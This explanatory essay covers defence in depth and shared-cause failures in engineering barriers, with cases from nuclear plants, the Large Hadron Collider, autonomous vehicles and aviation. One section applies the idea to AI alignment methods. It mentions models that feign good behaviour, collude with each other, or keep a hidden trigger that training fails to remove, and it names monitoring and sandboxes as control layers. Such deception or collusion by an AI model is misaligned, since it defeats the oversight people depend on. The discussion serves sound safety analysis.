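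Staggering proof tests is a cheaper way to use the same idea. If technicians test one barrier halfway between the tests of the other, one has always been tested fairly recently when the other is most likely to have failed. The chance of a joint failure falls to five-sixths of the product of the two barriers' average chances of failure, compared with four-thirds for testing on the same day. Staggered tests also make it less likely that one tired technician leaves both barriers disabled.

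Software teams find it much harder to arrange such a pattern. Littlewood and Miller showed that different decisions during development make different behaviour likely. They found an optimal way to allocate development methods for systems in which any one version is enough, but no simple rule that engineers could verify in practice for majority votes among three versions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* identifies a further trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If two teams use the same test cases, for example, the faults that survive in both programs are the ones those tests cannot find.

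*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), the technical notes of the TIGARS project, summarises a NASA-funded experiment with missile-detection programs and a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. On average, using diverse programs reduced the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100. If one program fails once in 10,000 demands, a pair might therefore fail once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 demands. If the two programs failed independently, the pair would fail only once in 100 million.

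A factor of 10 is valuable, but the average does not show what a particular pair achieves. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that engineers have to assess the actual dependence between two versions, and that this is hard. A design can allow for this difficulty by requiring less of each barrier. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, an English nuclear plant, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. A later study found that the risk would still be tolerable if it failed once in 1,000 demands, and the regulator accepted this.

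### Shared causes in learned systems

Learned components add new ways for barriers to share a weakness. The advice in this table comes from the TIGARS notes, and Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, repeat it as guidance for the car industry, which the University of York publishes:

| Shared cause | How it defeats several barriers | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One dazzled camera misleads both the controller and its monitor | Sensors from different manufacturers, on independent channels |
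| Training data | Neither component has seen a person in a wheelchair | Different training sets |
| Base model | Two components adapted from one model inherit its mistakes | Different network designs; several networks combined |
| Supplier | One faulty tool affects everything built with it | Different development platforms |
| Weather | Heavy rain degrades cameras, lasers and brakes together | Divide the operating conditions by type of difficulty |
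| Management | One team builds the system and judges its own tests | A separate team for testing and evaluation |

The guidance predates companies building many products on a few large language models, so its advice on network designs only partly covers a shared base model. Two teams can add different training to the same base model and still inherit the same gap. A shared supplier, such as a contractor that runs tests for several AI developers, can also connect different companies.

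The TIGARS engineers recommend basing estimates of dependence on experiments where possible. Their own vehicle, a converted golf cart, measured distances with a stereo camera and with lidar, a laser sensor. The lidar was also used in a safety monitor meant to cover the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle in the blind spot or misjudged its distance, so the two sensors shared a gap despite being of different kinds. This problem had not appeared in a computer simulation.

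Retraining one barrier can create a weakness that it shares with another. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise attacks in computer-network traffic, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right. A vehicle's camera network could similarly improve on average but lose its ability to detect an object that the lidar also misses, which would make the pair more dangerous. The researchers did not study that case in a vehicle, but their results give no reason to rule it out. A company that retrains one barrier should therefore retest it on the cases that the other barrier handles poorly.

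A classifier's score gives some indication of which inputs are difficult for it, whereas a programmer rarely knows this about a conventional program. The TIGARS team used such scores to train a second network on the cases that were difficult for the first, and reported a significant improvement over one network. However, the second network receives only the inputs on which the first has low confidence, so it cannot correct the first network's confident mistakes, which are often the ones that matter most for a safety barrier.

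Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that diversity adds complexity and gives attackers more to attack. The advice is therefore to choose differences that address a known shared cause of failure rather than add as many as possible.

### Whether AI safety techniques share failures

The developers of general-purpose AI face the same question about their training methods. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven techniques for making a model behave as intended. They judged whether each could fail under seven conditions:

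- the technique costs too much in money or performance;
- the model's abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps;
- the model learns early in training to feign good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow bad habit produces bad behaviour in general;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

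Their summary table gives these results:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them by written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal activity | 2 |
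| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker models, whose work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques need few extra resources and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. Using them together therefore gives much less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition on the list clearly defeats both. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or combines well with ordinary training.

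These are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call highly exploratory. Their summary table lists iterated amplification as not prone to feigned good behaviour or collusion, for example, but they write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. Counting conditions also treats them as equally likely, and two techniques that share a condition need not always fail together. The concern does have some experimental support. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard methods together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

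Dung and Mai advise favouring techniques that fail differently, even if they are less reliable. Suppose a developer's current technique fails one time in ten. Adding a similar one that fails one time in 20 would leave both failing together one time in 25 if 80 per cent of the second technique's failures coincided with those of the first. Adding an unrelated technique that fails one time in five would reduce the joint figure to one in 50. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, but consider them promising additional layers because they work so differently. For instance, a sandbox with no network connection does not depend on what the model learned.

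### Many alarms and one beam dump

Barriers that detect danger in different ways can still depend on one device to respond. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, the proton beams store enough energy to damage the machine, so the operators need a way to remove them quickly. According to *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (2016), beam monitors, the magnet power systems and the experiments can all request their removal. All the requests go to one beam interlock system, which signals the beam dumping system to extract the beams and blocks the injection of new ones.

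The shared last step limits what more detectors can achieve. If three independent detectors each miss a fault one time in 100, all three miss it once in a million. If the dump then fails once in 10,000 demands, the whole arrangement fails about once in 9,900. A fourth detector would make almost no difference. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

The collider's engineers therefore strengthened the dump itself. Fifteen magnets, called kickers, deflect the beam out of the ring, and the system is designed to work with only 14. *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016) lists the failures that should never happen in the collider's lifetime because they would cause severe damage, including a missing trigger signal and fewer than 14 kickers firing. The system also monitors its own power supply, cooling and vacuum, and if it detects a fault, it dumps the beam while it can still do so cleanly.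 A Simplex monitor works on the same principle, handing over control while the simple controller can still maintain safety.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, uses the collider to argue that engineers generally cannot reduce safety to separate limits on a few quantities, because common causes, human actions and the order of events also matter. The designers kept some functions separate for this reason. The ATLAS experiment has a safety system that can act independently of its routine controls, and the interlocks that protect people are separate from those that protect the machine, except for a signal that can request a beam dump.

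Barriers can share an assumption as well as a device. In September 2008, during tests of the collider's magnets, an electrical fault caused an arc that released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov recounts that the flow was well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis, and the engineers had to revise both the analysis and the protection. If one analysis sets the worst case too low, every barrier designed to it may be too weak.

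### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an assumption of this kind failed at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. A very strong earthquake cut the plant's external power. The operating reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high reached the site, where the protection was designed for a height of about 6 metres.

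The water disabled most of the generators, along with pumps, switchgear and batteries, so the Level 3 safety systems of several reactors lost power at once. At Level 4, the staff had to improvise among debris and rising radiation, with few working instruments and little light, and three reactor cores melted. At Level 5, earthquake damage and power cuts hampered communications and evacuation, and officials had to abandon the emergency centre near the plant.

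The plant's generators were somewhat diverse, since most needed seawater for cooling but a few used air. Two of the air-cooled generators were in another building and stayed dry, but the water flooded the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors. Only one generator, at Unit 6, kept working, and it supplied both Unit 6 and Unit 5. Air cooling protected against the loss of seawater pumps but not against a flood in the basement.

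The Onagawa plant was nearer to the earthquake's centre than Fukushima and was hit by a tsunami of similar height, but its reactors shut down safely, mainly because of one Level 1 decision to build on higher ground. At Fukushima, an error in that decision defeated the later levels because their equipment stood on the same low site. Management was a second shared cause, because the operator's own engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company did not strengthen the plant before 2011.

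### Complexity and complacency

Fukushima could be an argument for better barriers or for doubting defence in depth itself. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, had doubted it long before the accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to intervene. Safety devices add parts and interactions, so they can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

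Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, extended the argument to people. In a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, he described three ways redundancy can backfire. An added guard might be the one who helps a thief. Each guard may also leave a problem to the others. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

A second barrier can increase accidents if it causes them itself or if overconfidence in it makes demands more frequent. Suppose a machine needs its one barrier once a year, and the barrier fails one time in 100. Adding a second barrier with a beta factor of 10 per cent reduces accidents from 0.01 to 0.00108 a year. The second barrier would do more harm than good if it caused an accident more than about once in 112 years, or if overconfidence made demands more than nine times as frequent. If the two barriers share most of their failures, a much smaller rise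 in demands would cancel the benefit.

Defenders of redundancy point to organisations that do well despite complexity, such as the aircraft carriers and air traffic control that Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley studied in the 1980s. Crews there constantly check one another's work, and accidents are rare. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected that Perrow had defined complexity too loosely for anyone to test the theory. Perrow's leading example, Three Mile Island, also counts partly against his theory. A misleading indicator and confused operators led to the core melt, but the containment held and little radioactive material escaped.

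The containment and the Fermi plate were both passive, so simplicity alone does not explain the difference. The plate sat in the coolant flow and could block it, while the containment surrounded the whole process. Perrow's criticism therefore applies most strongly to barriers that act on the process or on one another. Designers should count the accidents such barriers could cause before crediting them with preventing any.

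### Failures that nobody sees

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, identified a weakness that exists even when a company adds nothing. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described how people under pressure to save money and effort gradually move towards the limits of safe operation. A mistake soon has visible effects in a system with one barrier, but when there are several, one can fail without anyone noticing that the safety margin has shrunk. Different people may each take a shortcut that looks harmless, and the barriers weaken together. Reason's latent failures build up the same way, because the barriers hide errors from the people who make them.

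This criticism fits the evidence from Buncefield, where people had grown used to a sticking gauge and a switch that often did not work. The usual response is to make hidden failures visible through proof tests, a display of every impaired barrier, and reports of each time one barrier had to make up for another. This works well for equipment, but less well if the managers who tolerate the shortcuts also decide what to test and report, which is why outside inspection matters. Neither Rasmussen nor Reason concluded that companies should have fewer barriers.

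### Accidents without component failures

Nancy Leveson argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliable and redundant components do not make a system safe if the danger comes from how they interact. Better maintenance cannot solve this problem. The beta factor and Eckhardt and Lee's formula describe the chance that barriers fail, so they do not cover a barrier that works as designed in a situation its designers misunderstood.

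An Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw in September 1993. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in flight, which would be extremely dangerous, an interlock blocked it until there was weight on both main landing legs. The aircraft touched down on one leg, and the other settled about nine seconds later. Until then, the interlock blocked reverse thrust, as specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. A second interlock with the same rule would have made the system more reliable, but it would also have blocked reverse thrust during those nine seconds.

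Defenders can reply that some barriers, such as a fence or a missing credential, work whatever caused the danger. Leveson's criticism applies much more to barriers that have to interpret the situation, such as the interlock at Warsaw or a learned monitor. Her method, STPA, is a useful addition to the calculations for these barriers. Any further barriers that result from its findings need the same examination.
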